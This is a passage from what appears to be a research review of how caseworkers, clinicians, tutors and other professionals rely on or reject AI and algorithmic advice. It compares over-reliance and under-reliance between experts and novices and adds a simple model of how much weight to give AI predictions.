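Caseworkers also discounted scores that disagreed with their own assessment. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old records and to particular risk factors, and that it didn't account for context. Screeners in Allegheny County gave much the same reasons in interviews. The Douglas County transcripts are better evidence of what workers say at the time, because they don't depend on memory. But they can't show whether a reason led to the decision or only justified it.

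Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score. They saw no principled resistance to the tool, and concluded that it had little opportunity to affect decisions because workers disregarded scores that seemed uninformative or wrong. The recordings were made soon after the county introduced the tool, and workers' habits may have changed since.

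Workers changed their minds only twice, but this does not prove that they relied too little on the scores. If workers accept a score when it matches their judgment and explain it away when it doesn't, it can never correct their mistakes. But they may have been right to explain it away, and the transcripts don't show what later happened to the families. The closest evidence comes from the other Colorado trial. Teams there saw the scores and still left some high-scoring children alone, and those children went on to experience roughly average harm. If the Douglas County teams were as good at choosing, most of their dismissals were sound.

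The transcripts could also miss the kind of influence Grimon and Mills describe. A score of 17 might prompt someone to ask who has custody, and the answer might settle the case before anyone has stated a view. An observer looking for changed decisions would find none, even though the team would have decided differently without the score.

### Advice that can be marked right or wrong

Experts can look up the answers to questions about benefit rules, so researchers don't have to judge what would have happened to a family. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income Americans buy food. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) report in *Due Process on Hold* that it served about 41.7 million people a month in fiscal year 2024. Its rules are complicated. For example, an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income,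 but a younger client without a disability can't.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and they help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide who gets them. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, based on mistakes that auditors often find in real cases. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

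The chatbot was a simulation. The researchers had language models write answers in advance, and SNAP auditors helped pick the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set how often the chatbot was right, from 53% of the time for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. The average was 57% with chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time, 73% with chatbots that were right 80% to 93% of the time, and only 76% with chatbots that were almost always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau".

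For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a right suggestion and others a wrong one. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers answered wrongly about 27% of the time after seeing a correct suggestion. This is the under-reliance rate, because a wrong answer meant they had rejected the suggestion. After a wrong suggestion, they answered wrongly 81.5% of the time. The over-reliance rate is at most that high, because some of them may have rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong option.

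On easy questions, 75 in 100 caseworkers were right in the group without suggestions, compared with only about 30 in 100 after a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions therefore led at least 45 in 100 to give up a right answer they would have reached alone. Across all 35 questions, the drop was smaller, about 20 in 100, because many caseworkers would have been wrong anyway.

Caseworkers showed some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. On easy questions, they rejected at least 30% of wrong suggestions and about 15% of right ones. On hard questions, their score without help was the same as if they had guessed among four or five options, so they had little knowledge for judging suggestions. They still rejected about a third of the right suggestions on those questions.

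The contrast between easy and hard questions is probably exaggerated. Gosciak and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the group without suggestions did on them, sometimes using as few as eight answers. Some questions will have been counted as easy or hard only because a few people guessed well or badly. This makes wrong suggestions look more damaging on easy questions, and right ones more helpful on hard questions, than they were. The figures for all 35 questions do not have this problem.

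Which error does more harm depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, had built a real chatbot for caseworkers that answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. At that accuracy, the rates for all 35 questions imply that caseworkers would reject a right answer on about 23 questions in 100. Wrong suggestions would lead them to give about 3 fewer right answers per 100 questions than they would with no chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues also conclude that unused right suggestions were a much larger problem than wrong suggestions.

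The researchers think caseworkers rejected correct suggestions because they did not trust the chatbot. The caseworkers' estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Inattention may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain most of the under-reliance. About 37% of participants failed a check that asked them to pick a particular answer, and someone who clicks at random will reject many correct suggestions, but the results were similar without those participants.

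The test was easier than real work because caseworkers did not have to phrase a question for the chatbot, and Nava's real chatbot did worse when it had to answer in free text (76%). But the test was also harder because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas at work they could check a doubtful answer in the policy manual. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarizes an evaluation that combined a trial with a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

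### Experience among the caseworkers

Caseworkers with more years of experience and those who said they knew the material scored only slightly higher on the test. The best predictor of a high score was believing that the chatbot was accurate. This belief was almost unrelated to the chatbot's actual accuracy, so it did not reflect good judgement. The belief helped because most of the chatbots were more accurate about the rules than the caseworkers were, so people who followed more of their advice got more answers right.

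These comparisons are weaker evidence than the effect of the chatbot because experience was not randomly assigned. A test score also depends on both what people know and how they use advice, so veterans could know more of the answers but lose that advantage by rejecting more of the chatbot's correct answers.

Nava states that such tools improve accuracy, particularly for newer staff. That could be true even if newer staff don't rely on the tools any better than experienced staff do. If a newcomer scores 40% alone and a veteran 58%, and both reach 70% with a chatbot, the newcomer gains 30 points and the veteran 12. The newcomer would gain more because they started lower, and we couldn't tell from the gains which of them was better at spotting a wrong suggestion.

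## Do experts and novices differ in other professions?

None of the trials in social services gave lay people the same cases and advice as trained staff, but researchers in education, medicine and recruitment have given the same task to people with different levels of expertise. Many also report responses to right and wrong advice separately, which the recidivism study in Catalonia did not do reliably.

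### Tutors and people from Prolific

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 Prolific participants to judge whether tutors had praised their students effectively. Effective praise was specific and credited the student's effort rather than talent, so "good job" would not count. Two senior tutors had marked each response as effective or not, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

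All participants studied the same guidelines and examples. They then judged 100 responses in five rounds of 20. In one round they had no help, and in the other four they saw GPT-4's predictions, which were right 80% of the time. In three of those four rounds, they also saw explanations in the form of highlighted words, written reasons or both. The last three rows of the table average the four rounds with AI.

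| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Under-reliance rate | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The Prolific participants followed more of the AI's wrong predictions than the tutors did and rejected fewer of its right ones. Both differences were statistically significant in three of the four rounds with AI, all except the one with written reasons alone. Because the AI was usually right, the Prolific participants were 3.5 points more accurate than the tutors over all five rounds (p = 0.024). Neither group matched the AI's accuracy of 80%.

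The tutors were only slightly better than the Prolific participants at telling wrong predictions from right ones. They rejected about 30% of the wrong predictions and 18% of the right ones, a gap of 12 points, compared with 10 points for the Prolific participants. The main difference was that the tutors disagreed with the AI more often. At these rejection rates, the two groups would have been equally accurate with an AI that was right in about 58% of cases, and the tutors would have been more accurate with a worse AI.

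The tutors' expertise at this task is doubtful. Without AI they did no better than people from Prolific, and answering "effective" every time would have scored 65%. The tutors were 22 on average and none was over 29, while the Prolific participants averaged 39. Chen and colleagues call the tutors experienced but do not say how long they had tutored.

The over-reliance rates also include many errors that people would have made anyway. The wrong predictions were GPT-4's own mistakes, on responses that people also found hard. Without AI, both groups misjudged slightly more than half of these responses. Seeing the wrong prediction raised that error rate by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for Prolific participants. On the other responses, seeing the right prediction lowered the error rate by 7 points for tutors and 11.5 for Prolific participants. The AI therefore influenced the lay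 group more in both directions, but Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much it improved the two groups' overall accuracy (p = 0.34).

### How common is the tutors' pattern?

Some researchers treat this pattern as general. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes experts as prone to under-reliance and novices to over-reliance. For example, it cites an experiment by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

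*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports something similar among teams in a question-answering contest, though these teams differed in skill rather than profession. Strong teams tended to reject correct AI answers and weak teams to accept wrong ones, while middling teams balanced the two errors best. Both errors were rare. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to get help from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first.

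Medical research gives the rule less support. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review, covers 11 studies of how expertise affected clinicians' responses to AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than novices in four, and the other seven found no clear relationship. The review also found that AI improved the accuracy of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

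A tally like this gives small and large studies equal weight, although a small study can easily miss a real difference. It also combines rejections of right and wrong advice, so individual studies that report both errors, rejecting right advice and following wrong advice, are more informative.

### Radiologists and other physicians

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

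The radiologists distinguished right advice from wrong advice better than the other physicians did. They rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. The radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI.

Despite that dislike, radiologists diagnosed about as accurately with "AI" advice as with "human" advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The same was true of the other physicians.

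Wrong advice misled many people in both groups. Among radiologists, 28% got both of the wrong-advice cases wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. These shares imply that, after wrong advice, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 62% of the time. After right advice, radiologists were wrong about 10% of the time and the other physicians about 25%.

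Unlike the tutors, the radiologists made fewer errors of both kinds. But they read X-rays better to begin with, and nobody in the experiment worked without advice, so their lower error rates don't prove that they judged the advice better. Radiologists were 40 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the gap for the other physicians was about the same (38 points).

### Does an explanation help one group more?

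Two years later, much the same team reused the X-rays to test the effect of explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians. This time all the advice was correct, so the experiment could measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Participants agreed or disagreed with the proposed diagnosis, and agreeing counted as an accurate answer. Some X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that had led to the diagnosis.

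The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66% among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first result is statistically significant, but these results don't show that explanations help only non-radiologists, or help them more than radiologists, because neither test compares the two groups.

Neither conclusion follows. Each p-value tests whether one group's gain differs from zero, and neither compares the two groups. A p-value of 0.120 also doesn't show that the arrows did nothing for radiologists. The best estimate is still that they helped by 3.41 points, though chance is harder to rule out.

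To ask whether the groups differ, one has to test the difference between the two gains, which is 5.66 − 3.41 = 2.25 points. The p-values give a rough idea of how uncertain each gain is. They imply a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 2.8 points for the non-radiologists and 2.2 for the radiologists. The difference between the gains is less certain than either gain alone, because it contains both errors:

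√(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.5 points.

The difference of 2.25 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.5, and a test of it would give a p-value of about 0.5. The data are compatible with the non-radiologists gaining anywhere from 5 points less to 9 points more than the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues did not include this comparison in their regression. They also recruited fewer than the 128 people per group they had planned, which made a real difference harder to detect.

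The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and an "AI" label, they agreed with the right diagnosis 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the others. Gaube and colleagues noticed that the arrows seemed to help radiologists a good deal on the hardest X-ray.

Testing the difference between the groups also changes the interpretation of some of the teams' other results. In the 2021 experiment, only the radiologists rated "AI" advice significantly lower than "human" advice, but the other physicians leaned the same way, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). In the 2023 experiment, an "AI" label raised radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses by 0.32 points and the other physicians' by only 0.06, and this difference between the groups is probably real (p ≈ 0.03).

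### Experience and wrong advice in medicine

Several other medical studies compare people at different stages of their careers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

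| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others and were no more likely to make mistakes when the suggestion was right. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

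In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians, who chose between two kinds of ear disease and a normal eardrum. Participants first judged the photographs without AI, as a baseline, and then again with invented AI predictions, of which 18 were right and 3 wrong.

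| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy where the AI was right: alone → with AI | Accuracy where the AI was wrong: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues' table shows that the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points on the three photographs with wrong advice, slightly more than any other group's. This contradicts their conclusion, based on an index of automation bias, that wrong predictions did not mislead these physicians. The group was still the most accurate because it had started so far ahead. It lost about a third of its correct answers and the students lost half, so experience may have given some protection. With only three photographs, the estimate is rough.

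The counts for all 259 participants show that they corrected 51% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) and kept 46% of their right first answers when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). Some changes were not responses to the AI, since participants switched to a wrong answer in 9% of cases where their first answer and the AI were both right.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

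The largest contrast comes from one of the smallest studies, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians decided from written records whether children had autism. Each clinician judged four children, two of them with a tool that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool's suggestion was wrong, trainees never gave the correct diagnosis, while clinicians who had finished their training did so 67% of the time. When the suggestion was right, trainees were correct 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%.

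The percentages imply that only ten decisions followed a wrong suggestion. The trainees got 0 of 4 right and the trained clinicians got 4 of 6. This looks like an extreme form of the tutors' pattern, but one more right answer would have raised the trainees from 0% to 25%. The gap after right suggestions, 11 of 16 against 9 of 16, could also easily be due to chance.

### Do senior doctors turn down good advice?

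Most of these medical results suggest that experienced clinicians over-rely on AI less. The evidence on under-reliance is more mixed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed images of the ear, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. When the recommendation contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

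After rejecting a recommendation, the professors gave the right diagnosis in only 11 of 26 cases (42%), and the junior residents in just 8 of 48 (17%). The professors therefore seem to have rejected too much good advice, but to have had better reasons than the juniors for doing so.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) also reports that experts resisted good advice. Four experts and 18 other endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and judged whether abnormal tissue was present. The AI was right in about 85% of the 1,034 decisions analysed.

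According to Roser and colleagues, experts were more likely than other participants to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was right (p = 0.042). This finding rests on only 11 such changes. When the AI was right, experts changed 21 answers, 5 of them from right to wrong, and the others changed 76, 6 of them from right to wrong. A test on those 97 changes gives the same p-value. In all 11 cases the AI had agreed with the person's first answer, so it is odd to call the change a preference for one's own judgement.

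When one counts all decisions instead of only the changed ones, the groups are nearly identical.

| | Experts | Other endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after right advice | 46 of 240 (19%) | 119 of 640 (19%) |
| Wrong after wrong advice | 28 of 42 (67%) | 71 of 112 (63%) |
| Own error corrected after right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |

In the last row, relative AI reliance, the experts seem less likely to accept a correction from the AI. The difference could be chance, and with four experts it may reflect the habits of one or two people. The experts had made slightly fewer errors without the AI, which is why the two groups had similar results in the first row.

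### Groups that behaved alike

In recruitment, people who worked in the field hardly differed from novices. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran the same experiment with 370 university students and then with 242 people who worked in human resources. Participants had 45 seconds to read each of 16 CVs and decide whether the applicant met the criteria for a management job. Some worked alone, while the rest saw advice that was described as coming from an AI or a colleague and was right 75% of the time.

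| | Students | Human resources employees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Over-reliance rate | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| Under-reliance rate | 27.3% | 28.6% |

The rates combine advice from both supposed sources. In both groups, overall accuracy was about the same with advice as without it, because wrong advice lowered accuracy about as much as right advice raised it.

The two groups differed little in expertise, though. The employees were 27 years old on average, with about three years in human resources, and only 55% worked in recruitment. Half of the students also had some experience in the field. The researchers wrote the CVs so that each applicant either met the listed criteria or did not, so the task depended more on careful reading than on knowing what makes a good manager. The equal scores without advice suggest that the employees had no advantage at this task,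 so we can learn little from it about how an advantage affects reliance.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) deliberately gave physicians a task that did not draw on their professional knowledge. They recruited the physicians through Prolific and reused an experiment that Vinas and colleagues had previously run with anonymous internet users. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

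In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive" to it. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, and so withheld a useful drug from many people. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, so the correct rating was 0, but another 118 physicians rated it at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

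Lay volunteers had shown the same pattern. But the physicians and volunteers took part in separate studies, and only the physicians heard that the labels came from an AI, so a moderate difference between them could have gone unnoticed. Vinas and colleagues also point out that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. That could explain why the physicians followed the labels at first, but not why their ratings did not reflect the recoveries they had seen.

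McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, report that showing predictions with information about their uncertainty brought non-experts to the level of experts. They asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven hypothetical apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants then saw a model's prediction and made a second estimate. Four of the five groups also saw a graph of the model's uncertainty. The researchers classified the 67 people who had lived off campus in or near Cambridge as experts and the other 28 as non-experts.

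The experts' first estimates were closer to the model's predictions than the novices' were (p = 0.03), and the experts revised their estimates less (p = 0.005). After the revision, the two groups were about equally close to the model (p = 0.70).

The groups' estimates were equally close to the model's, but that does not mean they were equally accurate. The apartments did not exist, and the researchers treated the model's prediction as the true price, even when awarding a $30 bonus to the three people who came closest. No prediction could therefore be wrong, and someone who copied every one would have had a perfect score. The uncertainty graphs may not be the reason the groups performed similarly, since the comparison includes people who saw only the prediction. The graphs seemed to move people closer to the model, even when they showed almost no chance that the predicted price was right,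 but the evidence for this effect was weak (p = 0.07).

### When the AI does the work

Supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out work in many steps, is a broader task than following or rejecting a prediction. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) use an agent for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers classed 8 as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data science skills and experience.

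Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a proxy outcome. By default, the agent built the proxy from the same information it then used to make predictions. For instance, it might count everyone with short hours and few meetings as having left, then predict departures from hours and meetings. Such a model looks almost perfect because it only reproduces the rule that defined the proxy. Of the 15 submissions with a working model, 11 had this flaw.

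| Average score | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of the work afterwards | 51% | 22% |

Two experts and no novices realised that their model was circular. But the novices scored about 15 points higher for completeness on average. Half of them produced a full set of working code and example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Across both groups, the people who understood their work best had finished only 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the rest (p = 0.015).

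Much of the work that the experts chose not to delegate was work the agent tended to do badly, so their output alone may overstate how much they under-relied on it. Seven of the eight were in the study's high-trust group, so they did not generally distrust AI. Not all of the experts were careful, however. Three scored zero on understanding, including one who delegated everything to several agents and ran out of time before checking the result.

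The study had 20 participants from one company, so the difference in validity could easily be chance, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They also don't report over-reliance or under-reliance rates, because an agent's work contains many decisions, often a mix of sound and unsound ones.

### The comparisons side by side

The table shows which group made more errors after wrong advice (over-reliance) and after right advice (under-reliance). These errors include some that people would have made without any advice. "Unclear" means that the figures above are not enough to tell which group made more errors.

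| Study | More expert group | Less expert group | Over-reliance among the more expert | Under-reliance among the more expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors | 48 Prolific participants | Lower | Higher |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 138 radiologists | 127 other physicians | Lower | Lower |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | 106 radiologists | 117 other physicians | Not measured | Lower |
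| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists (27 radiologists in all) | Less experienced radiologists | Lower | About the same |
| Hedman and colleagues | 34 physicians with 11 or more years | 225 students and less experienced physicians | Lower | Slightly lower |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Radiographers | Radiography students | Lower | Unclear |
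| Leroy and colleagues | Trained clinicians (21 clinicians in all) | Trainees | Lower, from ten decisions | Unclear |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Professors | Residents | Unclear | Probably higher |
| Roser and colleagues | 4 expert endoscopists | 18 other endoscopists | About the same | About the same |
| Cecil and colleagues | 242 human resources employees | 370 students | About the same | About the same |
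| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Lay volunteers in earlier experiments | Similar pattern | Not measured |
| McGrath and colleagues | 67 people who had lived in the area | 28 people who had not | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 professionals with more data science expertise | 12 with less | Unclear | Unclear |

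## Why might expertise improve reliance in one task and impair it in another?

The professionals in these studies did not differ from novices in any consistent way. Tutors rejected more of an AI's predictions, both right and wrong, while radiologists made fewer errors than other physicians whether the advice was right or wrong. One likely reason is that expertise combines several traits. An expert may judge cases better without help, know facts the AI lacks, or recognise a prediction that can't be right. She may also just be more confident. Skill and knowledge should improve decisions made with an AI, but a simple model shows how misplaced confidence can cancel their benefits.

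### How much weight should the AI get?

Suppose a novice, an expert and an AI each estimate how many weeks a family will need a support service. All three are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero over many families. The variance, or average squared error, is 16 for the novice, 9 for the expert and 4 for the AI, so their typical errors are 4, 3 and 2 weeks. The errors are also independent, so whether the AI overestimates is unrelated to whether the person does.

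Each person combines the two estimates, giving the AI's a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*. This is the weight of advice again. The variance of the final estimate is

*w*² × AI's variance + (1 − *w*)² × person's variance,

which is smallest when

*w* = person's variance ÷ (person's variance + AI's variance).

The best weight to put on the AI's prediction is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 for the novice and 9 ÷ 13 = 0.69 for the expert. The expert should rely on the AI less, so professionals are not necessarily making a mistake when they move less toward a prediction than lay people do.

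| Who decides | Weight on the AI | Variance of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1 | 4 |
| Novice at the best weight | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Expert at the best weight | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| Expert who relies too little | 0.40 | 3.88 |

An expert who gives the AI a weight of only 0.40 is less accurate than the novice, despite knowing more. That weight would be right if her typical error were about 1.6 weeks, but it is 3 weeks. Any weight between about 0.51 and 0.87 would make her more accurate than the novice.

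The best weight also depends on the AI's variance. If a new version has a variance of 1, the expert's best weight on it rises from 0.69 to 0.90. If she keeps to 0.69 out of habit, her final variance will be 1.33, higher than the 1 she would get by copying the AI.

### Shared errors and bias

People and models often make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same records or because the same misleading detail fools both. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and their typical errors are *h* for the human and *a* for the AI, the best weight becomes

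*w* = (*h*² − *ρha*) ÷ (*h*² + *a*² − 2*ρha*).

| Correlation | Novice: best weight | Novice: final variance | Expert: best weight | Expert: final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 3.86 |

Both people should rely on the AI more, and have less to add to it, as their errors become more correlated with the AI's. The novice should copy the AI once the correlation reaches 0.5, and the expert should do so once it reaches two thirds. At that point the expert adds nothing, while a novice whose errors are independent of the AI's can still reduce the variance to 3.2. A novice can therefore contribute more than an expert if the novice's errors are less correlated with the AI's.

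Bias also affects how much weight a person should give the AI. *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making* distinguishes bias, where many people converge on the same wrong answer, from noise, where judgements vary although they should be identical. In the model, a person's average squared error is their variance plus their squared bias. If the expert's estimates are 3 weeks too high on average, her average squared error is 18, and she should give an unbiased AI a weight of 0.82, slightly more than the novice should. If the AI shares her bias, changing the weight will not remove it.

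### Knowing which predictions to doubt

So far, each person has given the AI's prediction the same weight in every case, but calibrated reliance means giving bad predictions less weight than good ones. Suppose the AI's variance is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 31 in the tenth, so the average is still 4. The table shows the final variance for people who can and can't recognize the tenth case.

| | Cannot tell | Can tell |
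|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.2 | 1.90 |
| Expert | 2.77 | 1.51 |

A novice who can spot the AI's bad predictions does better than an expert who can't. An expert who can spot them should give the AI a weight of 0.90 in ordinary cases and about 0.23 in the bad ones, which averages 0.83. If she can't tell the cases apart, she should give it a weight of only 0.69. People who are good at catching errors can therefore rely on an AI more overall.

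People can spot a bad prediction if they have private information, meaning facts about the case that the model lacks, such as a caller's account. They can also notice that a prediction is implausible given facts the model should have used, such as a very low score for a family with a long record. Noticing this requires a rough idea of the right answer, so people who judge cases well unaided should be better at it. Radiologists, for example, rated wrong advice lower than other physicians did. In Allegheny County, though, screeners often compensated for faulty scores without realising that the tool was broken.

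Professionals seem to use private information. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Schechtman and colleagues of an advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers choose which students to contact. The advisers plausibly based about two thirds of their interventions on context that the algorithm did not have.

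It is less clear whether the extra information makes judgements more accurate. In *A case study of long term work with five families*, two social workers spent eight months forecasting what would happen to families they knew well, and knowing the families did not guarantee good forecasts. The more experienced social worker was 12% more accurate than chance, and the other was 6% less accurate. They wrote their own questions, so one may have chosen easier ones, and two people are too few to show how experience affects accuracy in general.

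Professional discretion can also make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score set the recommended default. Judges overrode this default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

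People sometimes override a prediction because they have a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have accepted that these defendants were likely to reoffend and still thought that youth called for a shorter sentence. The weighting model can't be used to determine whether they were right, because it assumes that the person and the AI are estimating the same thing.

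### Are social workers more accurate without help?

The model also assumes that the expert's unaided estimates are better than the novice's, but there is little evidence that this is true of social workers' forecasts about families.

Fleming, Biggart and Beckett (2014), in *Effects of Professional Experience on Child Maltreatment Risk Assessments*, compared 40 British child and family social workers with 105 social work students. Each participant rated the risk in a short description of a child who might be suffering physical abuse, neglect or sexual abuse. The social workers gave lower ratings than the students, and more experienced social workers gave lower ratings than less experienced ones. The groups differed most clearly on questions about how severe the harm would be and how worried the participant felt.

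The cases were invented and had no true answer, so the study can't show whether the group that gave lower ratings was more accurate. Fleming and colleagues think experience may help people set aside their distress and weigh the facts, but they accept that it may also numb them to harm. In the model's terms, the groups differed in their average estimate, which could mean either more bias or less.

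Social workers who expected blame for a bad outcome also rated the risk higher, while the students' ratings had no significant relationship with expected blame. Experience may therefore add a source of error as well as knowledge. A worker who fears blame might follow a high score she believes is wrong, because overriding it would be hard to defend if the child came to harm. Fleming and colleagues did not show anyone a score, so this is a guess. They also analysed the two groups separately without testing whether the relationship differed between them, and the analysis of social workers included only 31 people.

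The sample also limits the results. The researchers left all 17 men out of the main analysis because men rated risk lower and were too few to study separately. The paper reports a 34% response rate for social workers, but only 40 of the 305 invited took part, which is 13%, about the same as for students.

Researchers can check forecasts about real referrals against what happened. In *Can Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events, and Outcomes?*, Meindl and Wilkins (2025) asked 63 social workers and students to predict what followed referrals to an English local authority, such as whether a child would come into care. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 2, and one who says 50% scores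 0.5.

The participants averaged 0.47, which Meindl and Wilkins describe as 6% better than chance. Some people seem to forecast better than others, since those who did well in the first survey tended to do well on a second set of referrals six to eight months later (r = 0.37). Experience, role and education did not significantly predict accuracy, but a sample of 63 could miss a moderate effect.

WWCSC's *Good judgement and social worker decision making* (2020) also found no relationship between accuracy and years of experience after qualifying. It seems to describe the trial that included Meindl and Wilkins's first survey, so it adds little independent evidence.

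### Social workers and an old version of ChatGPT

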